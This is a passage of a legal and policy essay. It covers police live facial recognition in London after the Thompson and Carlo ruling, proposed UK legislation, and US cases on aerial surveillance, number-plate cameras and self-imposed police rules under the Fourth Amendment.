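The Metropolitan Police began using live facial recognition in 2016 and made it fully operational in January 2020. On 23 February 2024, the cameras wrongly matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, with his brother as he passed London Bridge station. A court had issued a warrant for the brother, who had allegedly broken his bail after being accused of seriously injuring Thompson. Officers doubted the match but questioned Thompson, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. A picture of his passport on his phone confirmed his identity.

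Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, began a legal challenge in May 2024. The force asked the court to pause the case while it reviewed its policy, and accepted that some passages might have given too permissive an impression. It published a new policy on 11 September and later paid Thompson a settlement. The force had decided in March to review its policy, three weeks after it stopped Thompson and ten weeks before the claim, although Big Brother Watch presents the review as a result of the lawsuit. The litigation may well have affected what the force wrote.

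The new policy permits live facial recognition in three "use cases" and no others:

| Use case | Where the cameras may go | Who may be on the watchlist |
|---|---|---|
| A: hotspots | A crime hotspot or an access route within about 300 metres of it; or an area where missing people are likely to be | For crime hotspots, the five groups below; for missing-person hotspots, every missing person the force is looking for |
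| B: protective security | At or within about 300 metres of critical infrastructure, or of a public event where intelligence suggests a threat; or near transport access points | Nine groups, including people with terrorism convictions, people wanted by the courts and people whom a court has banned from the area |
| C: specific intelligence | A place where intelligence suggests that an eligible person is likely to be | Suspects in serious crimes, people wanted by the courts, certain supervised offenders, missing people, vulnerable people who need help, and victims of serious crime where necessary |

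The force used the cameras under Use Case B at the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2025 and at Heathrow Airport that November. Most of the legal argument was about crime hotspots, for which officers can list:

- people whom the local command wants because it reasonably suspects them of an offence of a type common in that hotspot;
- anyone suspected of a serious crime;
- anyone wanted by the courts;
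- people under a court order connected with the hotspot's offence types, if they could be arrested for breaking it;
- offenders whom the police, probation and prison services jointly supervise to protect the public.

A senior "authorising officer" approves the offence types for each hotspot from a list that includes theft, drugs, terrorism and immigration offences. The groups of people officers can list are narrower than the College's. Associates and witnesses have no category of their own, and officers can list a victim only in a serious case and with specific intelligence about where the victim will be.

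### How the force identifies a hotspot

The policy defines a crime hotspot as an area roughly 300 to 500 metres across where the crime rate, or the rate at which crime is rising, is in the top quarter for its command area. Police can judge this from crime data, intelligence or "operational experience as to future criminality". Lindsey Chiswick, the senior Metropolitan Police official responsible for the technology, explained the method in a witness statement:

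1. Analysts lay a fixed grid of hexagons over the map of London. Each side is 200 metres long, so a hexagon covers about ten hectares.
2. They score each hexagon on the number of crimes over three years, on the harm those crimes caused (using an index developed at Cambridge), and on the number of days on which crime occurred.
3. They adjust each score for the scores of the neighbouring hexagons. A cluster of robberies just over a boundary therefore still counts.
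4. They compare the hexagons within each command area, and those in the top quarter count as hotspots.

If a command area had 800 hexagons, about 200 would qualify. Because the comparison is local, a quarter of the hexagons in a quiet suburb can qualify even if crime there is low by London standards. The policy's definition doesn't specify the grid or the scoring, so the force could presumably change either without amending the definition.

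### Why the London policy passed

Thompson and Carlo argued that the policy still let officers put cameras almost anywhere busy. Holgate and Farbey disagreed. They applied Lord Sumption's test of whether the use of the cameras depended "on the will of those who apply it", and defined arbitrary decisions as those based on whim, caprice or malice. On this view, breadth alone does not make a power unlawful. They contrasted the London policy with the stop and search law that the Strasbourg court had condemned in *Gillan v. the United Kingdom* (2010). That law let an officer stop someone on a hunch.

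The judges relied most on the combined effect of the conditions. A deployment cannot go ahead unless it falls within a use case, complies with the watchlist rules, takes place at a permitted location, is proportionate in the view of an authorising officer, and meets the publicity requirements.

Dan Squires, the barrister who had also represented Bridges, replied that the policy did not connect the people on the list with the place, so police could look in north-east London for a man who lived and offended in the south-west. The force's barrister, Anya Proops, conceded that three of the five hotspot groups need no connection with the location: suspects in serious crimes, people wanted by the courts and supervised offenders. The judges thought the other conditions gave enough protection. They added that, if a watchlist can find some people, extra names make the deployment no more intrusive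 for innocent passers-by.

That last step is open to challenge. It is correct about the scan itself, because the camera reads every face however long the list is. But longer lists produce more false alerts, and the judges cited a 2023 test in which a list ten times as long produced about ten times as many. Thompson's brother was on the list because he was wanted by a court, and people in that group can be listed without any link to the place. The practical risk is small, since the force reported 12 false alerts between January and early October 2025, and four of those led to no contact with the person. But the extra names add to that risk, and the judges did not weigh the increase.

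Squires also objected to "operational experience" as a basis for choosing hotspots. The judges read it as the force's accumulated knowledge applied to a specific question about crime rates, not one officer's intuition. He dismissed the proportionality section as a restatement of the law, but the judges found that it also gives examples of sensitive places, such as clinics, schools, places of worship and polling stations, and warns that cameras may deter people from protesting. The authorising officer must consider whether a less intrusive method would work and must refuse any disproportionate deployment.

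The claimants relied mainly on estimates by Martin Utley, a professor of operational research at University College London. He calculated that 47% of London could fall within a crime hotspot and that access routes could bring the total to 85%. Chiswick replied that this included back gardens and the Thames. The force's model put 25% of London in hotspots, and only 7.6% in parts of hotspots where officers could set up a camera. When Utley counted only roads and paths, he arrived at 62%. That appears to be a share of London's roads, while the force's 7.6% appears to be a share of all its land. The judges did not need to choose between the figures. They excluded Utley's reports because the size of the area a policy covers does not determine whether the policy is clear enough to be lawful.

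They may also have settled on a lower standard than the appeal judges in *Bridges* had in mind. Those judges expected the location to "often, perhaps always" depend on whether police had reason to believe that people on the list would be there. Under the hotspot rules, high local crime is enough, and officers do not need to expect anyone in particular. Holgate and Farbey pointed out that neither court in *Bridges* had treated a reasonable suspicion of someone's presence as essential.

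### The two policies compared

| Condition | South Wales Police, as judged in 2020 | Metropolitan Police, from September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Any proper law enforcement purpose | One of three use cases |
| Who | Suspects, people wanted on warrants, vulnerable people and "other persons where intelligence is required" | A closed list of groups for each use case |
| Where | No criteria, only a description of past events | Hotspots, protected sites and events, or places indicated by specific intelligence |
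| Link between list and place | None required | Required for two of the five hotspot groups |
| Authorisation | A "Silver Commander" where possible, otherwise an inspector in the digital division | Written application to an authorising officer, who must refuse a disproportionate deployment |
| Proportionality | A general statement that watchlists must be necessary and proportionate | A three-stage assessment with examples |
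| Unmatched faces | Deleted immediately | Deleted immediately |
| Size of lists in use | Usually 400 to 800 people | 13,419 to 19,199 images |

The differences in purpose, people and place did most to change the result. Deletion was much the same in both forces. But the force with the lawful policy used far longer watchlists, as the last row shows. According to figures that the Equality and Human Rights Commission, the equality regulator, gave the court, the Metropolitan Police scanned about 1.7 million people in 130 deployments in the eight months after the new policy took effect. The average watchlist held 15,537 images, about 17 times as many as on Queen Street. A force with a better-written policy can use the technology much more heavily and still pass the "in accordance with the law" test, because that test concerns the limits on officers' choices, not the number of people affected.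 The proportionality test could take account of scale.

The two challenges also differed. Bridges could name safeguards that were missing. The judges in 2026 found it "telling" that Squires suggested none.

### What the judges left open

The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate, perhaps because *Bridges* had ruled that the effect on a passer-by was negligible. As a result, nobody asked the judges whether London needs this much facial recognition, whether every listed offence justifies it, or whether the top quarter is the right cut-off for a hotspot. The claimants did not rely on the equality duty either. They suggested that cameras might cluster in areas with large ethnic minority populations, but the judges found the point too thinly argued to decide the case. The judges accepted, however, that a discriminatory policy could fail the legality test.

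The judges also set aside evidence about how officers applied the policy. Some published watchlists from different deployments were exactly the same size, each with more than 10,000 names. The judges agreed that this was hard to explain as coincidence and that the force may have used the same list twice. But the case concerned the text of the policy, not how officers applied it.

Sir Mark Rowley, the Metropolitan Police Commissioner, called the ruling a "significant and important victory for public safety", according to Twickenham Nub News' *Met Police win landmark court case over use of live facial recognition*. 11KBW, the barristers' chambers that represented him, emphasised the finding that the policy contains "adequate and lawful constraints" on location in *Anya Proops KC and Raphael Hogarth for successful Met Commissioner*. Big Brother Watch, a critic of the force, maintains that the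 hotspot threshold is so low that police can use the cameras across most of the city, and notes that the force scanned 4.2 million faces in 2025.

William Page, who teaches at Birmingham Law School, made a more technical criticism on Inforrm, a media law blog. He thought the narrow challenge produced an incomplete analysis, which supporters may still use to argue for wider deployment. He singled out discrimination, reused watchlists and fixed cameras as unanswered questions, and thought the claimants missed an opportunity by barely arguing discrimination. His reading is the most accurate of the three. The judges found that the policy is law, which the claimants did not want, but they did not find that the force's use of the cameras is justified, though the word "victory" might suggest they did.

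Thompson said he would seek to appeal, and Big Brother Watch began raising money for the case. It is unclear whether the Court of Appeal has given him permission. Unless a higher court overturns the ruling, other forces can treat the London policy as a model that has survived a challenge on clarity.

Fixed cameras raise the most pressing open question. The claimants asked the judges to consider them, but the judges refused to speculate about future uses. The force had already tried cameras on lampposts and similar structures in Croydon. Over six months these scanned more than 470,000 people and led to 173 arrests, about one for every 2,700 people scanned, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). The force planned to extend the method to the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, and Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026)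 listed reports that permanent cameras would start scanning shoppers on Oxford Street in December. The 2024 policy mainly addresses temporary deployments, each with its own authorisation. But hotspot scores draw on three years of crime data, so a street that qualifies once will probably keep qualifying, and officers could authorise the same cameras there repeatedly.

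## How much of the police's own rules survives when a statute is written?

The government committed itself to a facial recognition statute before the High Court upheld the Metropolitan Police's policy, and it kept to that commitment after the ruling. When the Home Office opened a consultation on 4 December 2025, it thought the existing rules were too complicated to give officers the confidence to use the cameras "at significantly greater scale". Ministers had earlier told a parliamentary committee six times that the legal framework was "comprehensive", Computer Weekly reported, and had said that the College of Policing's guidance had solved the problems in *Bridges*.

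The new law will come in a Police Reform Bill, which ministers had not put before Parliament by 17 November 2026, so the police's rules can be compared only with ministers' promises. Three American states, Washington, Maryland and Virginia, have already enacted laws that followed voluntary rules, and those laws show which kinds of condition tend to last.

### What the government has promised

The consultation closed on 12 February 2026. It drew 1,261 completed online submissions and 588 emails, which the government did not treat as representative of public opinion, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). The government also relied on a survey of 3,920 adults in England and Wales, in which two in three supported police use of the technology.

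The government replied on 4 November with the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), which promised "specific powers and obligations" for the bodies it authorises to use the technology. The Home Office's announcement the same day, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), gave more detail. Police use must be "intelligence led and proportionate", and officers may use facial recognition only in areas where they believe wanted people could be present. Every technology must pass independent tests for bias by age, gender and race. A new watchdog will advise on standards and, in extreme cases, seek a court injunction to stop a force using a system. The government will also write a statutory code of practice for the police and a separate one for businesses, including shops.

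The code for businesses departs from the consultation, which proposed covering only law enforcement and raised the possibility that shops and others might have to give the framework "due regard". The government now also intends to cover other public bodies that use the technology for law enforcement or for some safeguarding work.

The same announcement mentioned £11 million to triple the number of live facial recognition vans. Ministers want the law partly so that the police can use the cameras more, which helps explain why they offer new powers along with new duties.

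### The promises compared with existing practice

The table compares the November announcement with the conditions that forces already followed. "Undecided" means the announcement contains no commitment on the point, though the bill or the code may still include one.

| Condition | What forces already did | Announcement of 4 November 2026 | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Relied on common law powers and general statutes | Specific statutory powers and obligations | Tightened, but also a firmer mandate |
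| Purpose | Used the cameras where "necessary and proportionate"; London had three use cases | Use must be intelligence-led and proportionate | Copied in general terms |
| Link between watchlist and place | London required one for two of five hotspot groups | Officers must believe wanted people could be present | Depends on the wording |
| Who may be on the watchlist | Followed College groups or a narrower local list | No commitment | Undecided |
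| Authorisation | Superintendent or above, under College guidance | No commitment | Undecided |
| Unmatched faces | Deleted them at once | No commitment | Undecided |
| Human check | An officer decided whether to stop someone | No commitment | Undecided |
| Public notice | Signs, websites and social media | No commitment | Undecided |
| Bias testing | The Home Office required tests of algorithms it paid for | Independent tests of every technology | Tightened |
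| Outside oversight | A camera commissioner without enforcement powers, and the Information Commissioner | A watchdog that can seek an injunction | Tightened |
| National standard | Guidance that forces could depart from, and a code to which they must have regard | A code that all forces must follow | Tightened |

So far the government has mostly tightened the rules on who oversees the police. It has said much less about what officers may do on the street, which is what the forces' own conditions mainly cover. Yet one of the consultation's stated aims was to limit officers' discretion over, for example, when they can use facial recognition and who can be on a watchlist. South Wales Police lost *Bridges* because of gaps on those two points.

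The power to seek an injunction is a gain for the public. Shaun Thompson needed campaigners' help to bring his case, which he began in May 2024, and he did not get a judgment until 2026. A watchdog with its own lawyers could act sooner, but it would still need to persuade a judge, and ministers expect it to seek an injunction only in extreme cases.

Immediate deletion of unmatched faces would be the easiest condition to copy into a statute. Liberty, the campaign group that backed Edward Bridges in court, praised the practice in its consultation response, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), and asked the government to make it a legal requirement. The systems already delete the data, so the police would not have to change their practice. A legal requirement would still matter, because a force might in future want to keep the images to trace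 someone's movements afterwards.

The law could also loosen existing practice. The consultation asked when police should be able to run facial recognition searches on other government records, such as the passport and immigration databases, if their own records fail to identify someone. Police normally search custody photographs, so such a power would make millions of people they have never arrested searchable. Liberty opposes it because people provided those pictures to travel or to prove their status.

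### Does a crime hotspot satisfy the new rule?

The promised requirement that officers "believe wanted people could be present" sounds like the condition the claimants wanted in *Thompson and Carlo*. The judges accepted that police can choose a location because crime is high, without expecting anyone in particular to be there. Whether the new rule would change that depends on whether officers must have particular people in mind.

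On one reading, officers need only believe that somebody on the list could walk past, and almost any busy hotspot would qualify. In Ilford in January 2026, the cameras raised 12 correct alerts from about 18,000 faces. The fixed cameras in Croydon led to about one arrest for every 2,700 people scanned. At that rate, officers could expect six or seven arrests from scanning 18,000 people, and at least one even on a street with a fifth of Croydon's rate. The rule would only restrict the police in quiet places, where they have little reason to send a van anyway. If 500 people passed a van in an afternoon, at Croydon's rate it would lead to an arrest about one time in five.

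A stricter version would require a reason to expect each group on the list to be in the area. Officers could still look for robbery suspects in a robbery hotspot, because the local command asks for people suspected of the offences common there. But London's list also includes three groups without any link to the place, such as people wanted by the courts, and the police would have to limit those groups to people with some connection to the area.

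The strictest version would apply to each person on the watchlist. Liberty comes close to this when it asks for "bespoke" watchlists, based on intelligence that the people sought may be in the area. Its evidence suggests that the Metropolitan Police does not tailor its lists in this way. Throughout 2025, every Metropolitan Police watchlist held between 14,919 and 16,883 people. In the first reports from 2026, all but one held between 16,834 and 16,966. The numbers hardly changed between Woolwich and Wembley, on opposite sides of London. Similar sizes do not prove that the names were the same, but it is hard to believe that officers considered whether each of 16,000 people might be nearby. If the law required that, hotspot deployments in their present form would have to stop.

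The government's wording fits the weakest reading best. "Could be present" is a low standard, and the announcement does not require *reasonable* grounds for the belief, which would let a judge test it. The Home Office also presents the Croydon pilot as a success, with a 10.5% fall in crime compared with the previous year. Those cameras stayed in the same place for about six months, so ministers can hardly intend a rule that would have ruled them out. (The fall in crime does not prove much by itself, since the announcement compares Croydon with its own past and not with similar areas.)

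A weak statutory rule might even lead police to weaken a stronger rule of their own. London's policy for deployments based on specific intelligence requires that an eligible person is *likely* to be at the location. If Parliament adopts "could be present", the force could lower its own test and still obey the Act. To tighten the rules, the bill would have to require reasonable grounds, connect the belief to the people on the list, and specify whether a map of past crimes counts as intelligence about where wanted people are now. A force could argue that it does, because people wanted for crimes often go where crimes happen. The Ilford alerts give that argument some support.

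Limiting facial recognition to serious offences raises a similar problem. TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws* reports that the minister, Sarah Jones, said she would not expect police to use it over an unpaid parking fine, which excludes very little. The Metropolitan Police counts an offence as serious if an adult could receive a year in prison for it, a definition that Big Brother Watch (2026) considers too broad to be a safeguard. The European Union's AI Act allows police to look for suspects with live facial recognition only for listed offences that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. Big Brother Watch wants Britain to list the offences too, because a threshold based only on sentences would let a future government extend facial recognition by raising the penalties.

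### Act or code?

William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who oversees police use of both, welcomed the plan. But in the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), published on 17 November, he listed seven questions that the government had not answered:

- Which oversight mechanisms will be in the Act, and which will be in the code?
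- What will the measures of necessity and proportionality look like?
- Who will decide whether a particular use of the technology works and is acceptable?
- What will "meaningful oversight" involve in practice?
- How will national technical and operational standards emerge?
- How will anyone enforce the rules on businesses?
- Will the watchdog have enough resources?

The fate of the police's own conditions depends most on whether they are written into the Act or left to a code. If the Act itself required a superintendent to authorise each deployment, only Parliament could remove the requirement. A minister could probably change a code with much less debate. Codes also differ in how strictly they bind the police, from the 2013 surveillance camera code, to which police need only have regard, to the one that ministers now say all forces "must abide by".

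The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) wants the detail in legislation. Its *Information Commissioner’s response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026) points out that regulators usually cannot enforce a code directly and must instead show a breach of the underlying law. If ministers choose codes, the ICO wants the Home Secretary to write them and Parliament to approve them. It also warns that a framework broad enough to cover every present and future technology might add little to data protection law, which already applies to all of them.

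Webster takes nearly the opposite view on drafting. In his response to the consultation, he argued that a statute that defines particular technologies soon goes out of date. He wanted Parliament to set the principles and the regulator to be responsible for the codes (*Home Office Consultation*). Compliance with the codes would be mandatory, and anyone who used the technology outside the rules would commit an offence. That could work if the codes were binding, but it would leave the most specific conditions outside the Act, where they are easier to weaken. The ICO's approach protects them better but requires more frequent amendments.

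The two regulators also disagree about who should have oversight powers. Webster wants a single contact point for police and the public, with primacy in law enforcement matters. The ICO objects to a single oversight body because the ICO would still have to enforce data protection law, and two regulators might give the police contradictory instructions. The ICO has an interest in the outcome, and so does Webster, whose office the government plans to merge into the new body.

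They agree that the present rules produce inconsistent practice. Webster has seen forces do things differently at recent deployments, and he wrote in February that nobody can rely on "self-regulation and voluntary standards" to protect human rights. In research for the ICO, 91% of respondents thought all forces should follow the same rules on facial recognition, but only 42% thought they did.

Liberty and Big Brother Watch would go much further than ministers have. Both take as their model the EU's AI Act, which bars police from using live facial recognition in public unless an exception applies and a judge or independent authority has approved it. In an emergency, police can start first but must apply for approval within 24 hours. Big Brother Watch would prefer an outright ban and treats the EU rules as the minimum. Liberty also wants 14 days' public notice of each deployment, except in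 urgent cases. It says police now often give notice only by posting on social media that morning. One such post by Croydon police had been viewed only 350 times two days later.

Big Brother Watch and Liberty differ on how the statute should treat shops. Big Brother Watch wants the statute to restrict private use because it thinks the ICO has failed to enforce data protection law. Liberty is not currently asking for that, but wants the law to apply whenever a private system leads to police action.

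Going by what ministers have announced, neither group has persuaded the government to require independent approval. Parliament was in much the same position in 1985, when it left telephone warrants with ministers. But MPs can now point to independent approval in the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 and the Police Act 1997, both of which Liberty cites.

### Scotland's different order

English forces are still buying the technology while the bill is being prepared. In August 2026, eight civil society groups asked Nottinghamshire Police to halt its planned roll-out (Collings, 2026, *EFF and Civil Society Groups Call on Nottinghamshire Police*). By the time Parliament votes, more forces will have cameras, trained staff and policies that they would rather not rewrite. Big Brother Watch complains that police trials tend to become permanent, citing Croydon as an example.

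The Scottish government intends to settle the legal position before police start deploying live facial recognition, according to Computer Weekly's *Scottish minister clarifies police facial-recognition approach* (2026). Police Scotland has not used the technology. Scotland already has a Biometrics Commissioner, under an Act of 2020, and has had a statutory code of practice on biometric data since November 2022. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Commissioner welcomes plan for strengthened legal framework around Live Facial Recognition* describes the code as already a comprehensive framework for police images.

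This order should make it easier to adopt strict conditions, since no force would have to give anything up. A Scottish law that required a judge's approval, for example, would not end any current operation. But the law may still not be strict. The Commissioner supports future use of the technology by Police Scotland, mainly to protect women and children from male violence. Scottish lawmakers can also see what English forces do, and may borrow the English rules.

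### Three American statutes

The British proposals suggest that lawmakers readily add outside checks but are slower to set the limits on day-to-day use. Enacted US statutes only partly fit this pattern.

In December 2018 Microsoft, which sold facial recognition software, published six principles for the technology: fairness, transparency, accountability, non-discrimination, notice and consent, and lawful surveillance. The company also asked for legislation. Its president, Brad Smith, feared a "race to the bottom" if responsible companies lost sales to careless ones. Joe Nguyen, a state senator who worked for Microsoft, sponsored Washington State's facial recognition law, which the governor signed in March 2020 and which took effect in July 2021.

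The law follows Microsoft's proposals closely in places. Microsoft wanted a person to review important decisions, and the law requires "meaningful human review" of decisions with legal effects. The law also requires suppliers to open their software to outside testing, as Microsoft proposed. On surveillance, the legislature went further. Microsoft had proposed that police should need a court order, or an emergency that threatened life or serious injury, to track a specified person in public. The law requires a warrant or urgent circumstances for ongoing surveillance, persistent tracking and any real-time identification, and provides a separate court order for missing people. That rule would cover a facial recognition van on a British high street, and police could not justify using the van just because the area was a crime hotspot.

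Washington's law applies only to state and local government. It omits Microsoft's principle on notice and consent, which would have affected shops and other private users, and a separate privacy bill that covered them failed in the same session. The Washington case also differs from the others because a supplier wrote the original rules, and the police had not volunteered for the warrant requirement.

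**Maryland.** In genetic genealogy, investigators upload crime-scene DNA to a family history website, find distant cousins of the person who left it and work through family trees to identify a likely suspect. The method became famous in 2018, when California police used it to arrest the man known as the Golden State Killer. An interim US Justice Department policy, which took effect in November 2019, limited the method mainly to murders, sexual offences and the identification of suspected murder victims. Investigators first had to search the national criminal DNA database and follow up other reasonable leads, and they could use only websites that warned customers about police searches. The policy bound the department's own agencies and investigations that it funded, and gave suspects no enforceable rights.

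Maryland's 2021 law kept most of this structure but tightened several conditions. It has a similar list of serious crimes, the same requirement to try the criminal database and other leads first, and the same rule about websites. However, investigators need a judge's approval before they start, whereas the federal policy relied on agreement between investigators and prosecutors. The website must ask its users for express consent as well as warn them. The law also makes some misuse of the data a crime and gives the people affected a right to sue. Maryland is the best American example of hardening, because the old conditions are recognisable in the new text and a court can now enforce them.

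Police cameras that read number plates record where each car was and when. The main protection is how quickly police delete these records, and Virginia's forces had chosen very different limits. The State Police had adopted a limit of 24 hours, while Fairfax County's police were keeping records for 364 days at the time of a lawsuit that ended in 2020. Many departments later bought cameras from Flock Safety, whose default is 30 days.

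A law that took effect in July 2025 requires police to delete the data after 21 days unless they need it for an investigation or prosecution. It also restricts sharing, requires audits and limits the purposes for which police can search the records, though they do not need a warrant to do so. The 21-day limit is much shorter than Fairfax's old one and slightly shorter than Flock's standard setting, but 21 times longer than the limit the State Police once chose for themselves. Forces still seem free to delete data sooner, but they now have little reason to.

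These three states are not a fair sample, since most voluntary rules are never followed by a statute. Maryland's law kept almost intact the specific conditions that fit easily into a legal text, such as a list of crimes or a duty to try other methods first. Virginia's forces had chosen retention periods from a day to almost a year, and the legislature set a limit close to the strict end of that range. The legislatures in Washington and Maryland also gave the decision to a judge, a condition no agency had imposed on itself. The British government has so far offered a new watchdog instead, but a watchdog that reviews a force's conduct afterwards cannot stop a particular deployment, as a judge can by refusing a warrant.

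## Do self-imposed limits make surveillance constitutional in the United States?

The FBI could loosen its informant guidelines without a constitutional problem because using informants is generally not a Fourth Amendment search. It is often unclear whether using newer technology is a search. In those cases, a deployer's own limits might make a system so weak that using it is not a search, or they might help to show that a search was reasonable.

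Baltimore lost with the first argument. Norfolk, Virginia, has won with it so far, but more because of the gaps between its cameras than because of any written rule. The second argument rarely works, except when police list the contents of a car they have impounded.

### Baltimore's surveillance planes

In 2020 the Baltimore police hired Persistent Surveillance Systems to photograph the city from the air. Its planes took one image a second, each covering about 32 square miles, and together they captured about 90% of the city for up to 12 hours a day. After a serious crime, analysts tracked the people and vehicles at the scene, which appeared as dots, to see where each had come from and where it went.

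Baltimore's aerial surveillance contract set limits that the technology did not require, including limits on image resolution and flight hours. A civil rights group sued, and a trial judge and a three-judge appeal panel sided with the city. In June 2021, in *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department*, the full Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit, which covers Maryland, Virginia, West Virginia and the Carolinas, ruled 8–7 for the group. The majority held that using the data was a search that required a warrant.

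| Limit in the contract | Why it did not save the programme |
|---|---|
| Each person appeared as a single pixel | Police could see which house a dot left in the morning, and could check it against street cameras and number-plate readers |
| Planes flew only in daylight | People do most of their travelling by day and follow habits, so police could often link one day's tracks to the next |
| The company deleted images after 45 days unless a case needed them | *Carpenter* had already treated seven days of phone location records as a search |
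| Analysts worked only on murders, shootings, armed robberies and carjackings | The planes still recorded everyone, so police could look back at the movements of people they had never suspected |

The majority distinguished short-term tracking in public, which officers could always do by following someone, from prolonged tracking that reveals a person's habits. It did not require the tracking to be perfect. A limit could therefore help the city only if it stopped the police from working out people's habits, and none of these limits did.

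By the time of the ruling the city had ended the contract and deleted most of the images, but the police had kept some for criminal cases, so the dispute was still live. Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson, who dissented, thought the court had denied the people of Baltimore the freedom to experiment with ways of reducing violence. His view is probably the best argument for giving weight to self-imposed limits. A city that restricts a new system and tries it for six months has behaved better than one that does neither, and if it loses in court anyway, the next city has less reason to adopt such limits. But the majority did take the limits into account, examining the programme as the city actually ran it and finding that it still revealed too much.

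### Norfolk's number-plate cameras

Norfolk's police rent 176 cameras from Flock Safety that photograph nearly every passing car. The software records the number plate and details such as the car's colour and roof rack, and officers can search for past sightings. Two drivers, Lee Schmidt and Crystal Arrington, sued the city. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia ruled against them in *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* on 27 January 2026.

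The judge allowed the plaintiffs to sue even though the police had never searched for their cars, because the cameras had photographed both cars and stored the pictures. Over about four and a half months, the system recorded one car roughly 475 times and the other 325 times. In a typical 21-day period, however, it produced only two or three clear readings a day. On days with several readings, they were on average 45 to 50 minutes and a few miles apart. The cameras stood in 75 clusters in a city with more than nine million feet of road, or about one cluster for every 23 miles of road. The judge accepted that a denser network could become unconstitutional at some point, but wrote that the answer for Norfolk was "not today".

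Norfolk kept its data for 30 days until Virginia's 21-day limit took effect. Flock Safety's *Automated License Plate Readers and the Fourth Amendment* attributes the result to this short period combined with the limited coverage. The coverage must have mattered more, because 21 days is three times the period in *Carpenter*, yet no rule limits it. *Opening Brief of Appellants*, by the drivers' lawyers, Soyfer and Frommer (2026), describes how a plan for 20 cameras grew to 172 as money became available. It also quotes the deputy chief of police, who wrote that the force would consider more sites when it had the funds. The police would therefore like to expand the coverage, although its limits made the system lawful.

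The retention limit was no longer self-imposed by the time of the ruling, and the judge warned that courts "may not reflexively defer" even to limits set by a legislature. A limit that a police chief can change presumably deserves even less deference. The 21-day limit also does not cover data that officers download. Soyfer and Frommer point out that an officer could download a car's records every few weeks and build up a much longer history.

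Norfolk's police set few limits on themselves. According to the same brief, the force had no policy when it installed the cameras in 2023. Months later it issued an order, and for almost two years the order's only guidance on permissible uses was "law enforcement purposes only". Nobody checked the search log until May 2025, by which time officers had made more than 230,000 searches. One officer had repeatedly entered "protestor identification" as the reason, and another had typed "la la la la". The brief is an advocate's account, but it cites the city's own records and testimony.

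The drivers appealed in February. The case was still before the Fourth Circuit in July, according to WV MetroNews' *Does Chatrie Put Flock Cameras on Constitutional Thin Ice?* (2026), so the court that ruled against Baltimore will also decide whether the gaps in Norfolk's camera coverage are wide enough for the system to be constitutional.

### Why a police manual does not define reasonableness

Once there has been a search or an arrest, the question is whether it was reasonable. The Supreme Court has twice refused to consult the police's own rules in deciding this, even though those rules record what the profession considers proper.

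In 1993 plain-clothes officers in Washington, D.C., saw a truck wait at a stop sign for more than 20 seconds, turn without signalling and speed away. They stopped it and saw bags of crack cocaine in the hands of a passenger, Michael Whren. Police regulations let plain-clothes officers in unmarked cars make traffic stops only if a violation immediately threatened other people's safety. Whren argued that a reasonable officer would have obeyed the regulations and that the traffic offence was a pretext to look for drugs. In *Whren v. United States* (1996) the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against him. The stop was reasonable, whatever the officers' motive, because they had probable cause to believe that the driver had broken traffic law. The justices did not want constitutional rights to vary with police rules, which differ between cities and change over time.

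*Virginia v. Moore* (2008) extended this to a state statute. Police in Portsmouth, Virginia, arrested David Moore for driving with a suspended licence, searched him and found 16 grams of crack cocaine. Under state law they should have released him with a summons. The justices again ruled unanimously for the police, because the officers had probable cause and a state can protect its residents more than the Constitution requires without making every breach of state law a constitutional violation. Treating such breaches as constitutional violations might also discourage states from adopting strict rules, since they would risk losing evidence each time an officer broke one.

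Whren and Moore both complained that officers had broken a rule. The reasoning that this does not make a search unreasonable also implies that following a rule does not make a search reasonable. If officers enter a house without a warrant, the search is unlawful even if they follow a detailed manual once inside, unless an exception such as an emergency applies. A person harmed by a broken rule may have other remedies, for example under state law.

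### The exception for inventories

When police impound a car, they usually list what is in it. This protects the owner's belongings, protects the police against false accusations of theft, and may reveal something dangerous. The police don't need a warrant or any suspicion, but they do need a standard procedure, which they write themselves.

In *Colorado v. Bertine* (1987), police arrested a man for drunk driving. Before his van was towed, an officer inventoried its contents, opened a closed backpack and found drugs. The Supreme Court upheld the search because the officer had followed standard procedures and nobody had shown bad faith. In *Florida v. Wells* (1990), after another arrest for drunk driving, police forced open a locked suitcase in the boot and found marijuana. The Court held the search unlawful because the Florida Highway Patrol had no policy on closed containers. The justices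 worried that an inventory without rules could become an excuse for "general rummaging".

The outcome thus depended on whether the police had a self-imposed rule. In *Whren* such a rule could not decide the outcome, because the officers had probable cause, which already limited whom they could stop. In an inventory, only the procedure prevents an officer from opening the bags of people he dislikes and leaving other people's alone.

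The procedure need not be strict. Under *Wells*, a force may tell its officers to open every container, to open none, or to decide by the type of container. Similarly, in England after *Bridges*, a precise policy can be lawful even if it permits a great deal.

*City of Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000) suggests that a police force could not defend mass surveillance in the same way, by showing that its rules leave officers no room to single anyone out. Police in that case ran roadblocks to look for drugs, under written directions to stop a fixed number of cars, treat every driver alike and never pick a car out of turn. The Supreme Court still found the roadblocks unconstitutional because their main purpose was ordinary crime control, and stops for that purpose generally require a reason to suspect the particular person. Baltimore's planes and Norfolk's cameras are also meant for ordinary crime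 control.

The Court was blunter in *Riley v. California* (2014), where police had searched the phones of people they arrested. The federal government conceded that a phone might lead officers to files stored on a company's servers, and proposed that agencies write protocols to deal with this. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the protocols were probably a good idea, but that the Founders had not fought a revolution "to gain the right to government agency protocols". The justices unanimously held that police generally need a warrant to search a phone.

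### Google's three-step protocol

A protocol might have a better chance if a judge approved it in advance. Something similar happened with *geofence warrants*, which specify a place and time instead of a suspect and order a company to say whose phones were there.

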